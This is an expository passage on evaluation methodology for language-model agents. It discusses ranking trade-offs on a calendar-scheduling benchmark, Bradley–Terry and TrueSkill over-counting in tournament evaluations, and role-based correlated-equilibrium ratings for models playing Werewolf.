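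To rank agents, a designer must first decide what counts as doing better. On the 45 tasks where every calendar change counted equally, a different model led on each of three criteria. Qwen 3.6 Plus got the most meetings scheduled, at 93.3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro caused the least unnecessary disruption but revealed the most about its calendar, more than three times as much as Llama 4 Maverick, which revealed the least. A single rating hides this trade-off, however the designer weighs the criteria.

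The scoring also has to match the instructions. In the tasks with unequal costs, agents see costs of 1, 10 and 100 for moving an appointment, because models hardly reacted to costs of 1, 2 and 3 in early trials. Zou and colleagues convert the costs back to 1, 2 and 3 for the leaderboard. An agent that moves two medium-cost appointments instead of one high-cost appointment therefore does better on the scale it sees (20 instead of 100) but worse on the scale that determines its rank (4 instead of 3).

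Missed meetings also need a penalty. An unscheduled meeting disrupts nobody's calendar, so an agent judged only on disruption would score best by never agreeing to anything. When Zou and colleagues plot cost against privacy, they assign each missed meeting the extra cost of the worst complete schedule.

### Batch fits and schedules that adapt

All ten games in Plomecka and colleagues' batch fit have two sides. Eight are two-player games, and in the other two each model controls a team of two. Each match produces one record, either a win for one model or a draw. Each game's records have the same total weight, so a quick game with thousands of matches counts no more than a slow one. A single Bradley–Terry fit then rates all the models.

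Reducing matches to pairs loses no information when there are only two sides. In a free-for-all, it would over-count the evidence, so adding free-for-all games would require a Plackett–Luce fit.

It is easy to over-count results, as happened in the two team games. To save money, Plomecka and colleagues used a scheduler to decide which pairs of models still needed matches. It starts with the same target number of matches for every pair, fits ratings to the results so far and calculates the confidence that one model is better than the other. Once confidence passes 95%, it lowers the target, eventually to zero. But the scheduler counted each team match as four results, probably one for each pair of opposing seats. This halved the apparent error, so a pair reached the 95% mark when the true confidence was only about 79%.

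The error did not affect the leaderboard's own fit, which uses one record per match, but it left the team games with fewer matches than intended. It barely changed the estimated share of matches the scheduler avoided, which was 61.7% overall and 61.9% in the eight games without teams.

A subtler weakness of this kind of scheduler is that it can stop testing a pair too early. It calculates confidence from the fitted ratings, which depend on results against common opponents as well as the pair's own matches. Suppose A reliably beats B and B reliably beats C. After a single match between A and C, the ratings may already give high confidence that A is better, so the scheduler stops testing that pair. If C in fact usually beats A, the error goes undetected. Requiring a minimum number of direct matches for every pair would guard against this while adding a modest number of matches.

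Splitting a multiplayer result into pairs does more harm when many agents face the same task. In *SKATE, A Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), language models write programming questions for one another and predict what the code will print. After each round, TrueSkill updates once for every pair of models. With six models, six sets of answers produce 15 updates, so the reported uncertainty is too small.

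Gould and colleagues also compared two ways of deciding which of two models wins. The first declares a draw when the models' rates of correct answers differ by less than 5 percentage points. The second uses a pass mark of 55% and declares a draw when both models pass or both fail, so a model that is right 80% of the time draws with one that is right 60% of the time. The first method separated the models more clearly, as expected, since the second discards most of the information in the scores.

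### Rating models by role in Werewolf

Werewolf, the eight-player game on *Game Arena*, has teams with unequal roles. Two players are werewolves who know each other. The other six form the village: four ordinary villagers, a Seer who can learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect one. The village wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win when there are as many of them as remaining villagers.

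The two sides do not have equal chances. To measure the balance, the developers had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats for 500 games under each of several rule sets. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of the time. The Seer could announce itself, and the Doctor could then protect it every night. A ban on protecting the same player twice in a row, along with changes to voting and speaking order, reduced the village's win rate to 56.7%.

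A model's raw win rate therefore depends partly on which roles it drew. This matters in a short tournament, but over the 31,472 games in the *Game Arena* ranking, each of the eight models filled about 31,000 seats on average, so the effect of random role assignment almost vanishes. A problem that remains even over many games is that half of all seats belong to ordinary villagers, who have no special ability and share the result with five teammates. Playing the Seer badly lowers a model's overall win rate only slightly, because the model is the Seer in only one game out of eight.

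The developers' alternative starts from a table of win rates. Let $v(m, r)$ be the share of games that model $m$ won in role $r$. They then define an imaginary game with three players. Two of them, A and B, each pick a model, and the third picks the role in which to compare the two. The payoffs are

$$u_A = v(m_A, r) - v(m_B, r), \qquad u_B = -u_A, \qquad u_{\text{role}} = |u_A|$$

Players A and B each try to pick the model with the higher win rate in the chosen role. The role player tries to pick the role in which the two models' win rates differ most, so that the comparison does not focus on roles that all models play equally well.

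The solution is a correlated equilibrium. A referee draws a role and two models from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part, and no player can gain on average by deviating from it. As with the coarse correlated equilibrium, the method uses the most even of these distributions, and a model's rating is its average payoff under that distribution. The developers preferred this to a Nash equilibrium, which might select a single role and make the ranking sensitive to chance results in that role.

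When one model is best in every role, the solution becomes simple. Whoever the referee tells to pick a weaker model would gain by switching to the best one, so A and B both always pick the best. The role player then gets zero whatever the role, and the most even distribution gives each of the four roles a quarter of the weight. Every other model's rating is its average shortfall from the leader. This example uses invented win rates:

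| Role | Seats | Leader's win rate | Other model's win rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 4 | 56% | 55% | 1 point |
| Seer | 1 | 58% | 46% | 12 points |
| Doctor | 1 | 57% | 53% | 4 points |
| Werewolf | 2 | 48% | 41% | 7 points |

With equal weight for each role, the second model's rating is 6 points below the leader's. If roles were weighted by seats, as in a raw win rate, the gap would be 4.25 points. The equilibrium gives more weight to the poor play as Seer than a raw win rate does, but here only because it weights all roles equally. The role player's search for revealing comparisons has no effect.

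The published ratings closely resemble this case. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is at 0.10%, and the other seven models range from −0.36% to −6.78%. In a separate analysis of teams, replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped in every role. Newer models have since overtaken these models from early 2026, so the ranking is now mainly of interest for its method.

These percentages reflect an adjustment the developers make before solving the game. To reduce the influence of noisy estimates, they replace each difference in win rate with the probability that one model's win rate, drawn from a bell curve, exceeds the other's. As printed, however, the curve's standard deviation for a win rate $v$ is $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, the spread of a single game, which does not shrink as more games are played. With win rates of 60% and 50%, the probability is about 56% regardless of the number of games. If the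 program follows the printed formula, the step mostly compresses all the gaps by a similar factor. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of games would make the step account for the amount of evidence.

The equilibrium ratings put the eight models in an order consistent with Elo and OpenSkill, with the same model first, but separated the top models better. Pairwise Elo gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview 124 points and GPT-5.2 122, a difference far smaller than the error. Their equilibrium ratings are −0.36% and −1.12%, and the error ranges overlap only slightly. The main benefit of the equilibrium method is the breakdown by role, which showed, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well overall for a middle-ranked model but poorly as Seer.

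The developers also tried to rank pairs of models as teammates. One pair beat another if both of its members won a game that both members of the other pair lost. The 28 possible pairs were too close to rank, and the developers suggest that missing data contributed, since 48% of the comparisons between pairs were empty. But pairs that share a model cannot oppose each other, which rules out 336 of the 756 comparisons. Only 32 of the remaining 420 were empty, so the results were more likely close because one pair of players has only a modest effect on an eight-player game.
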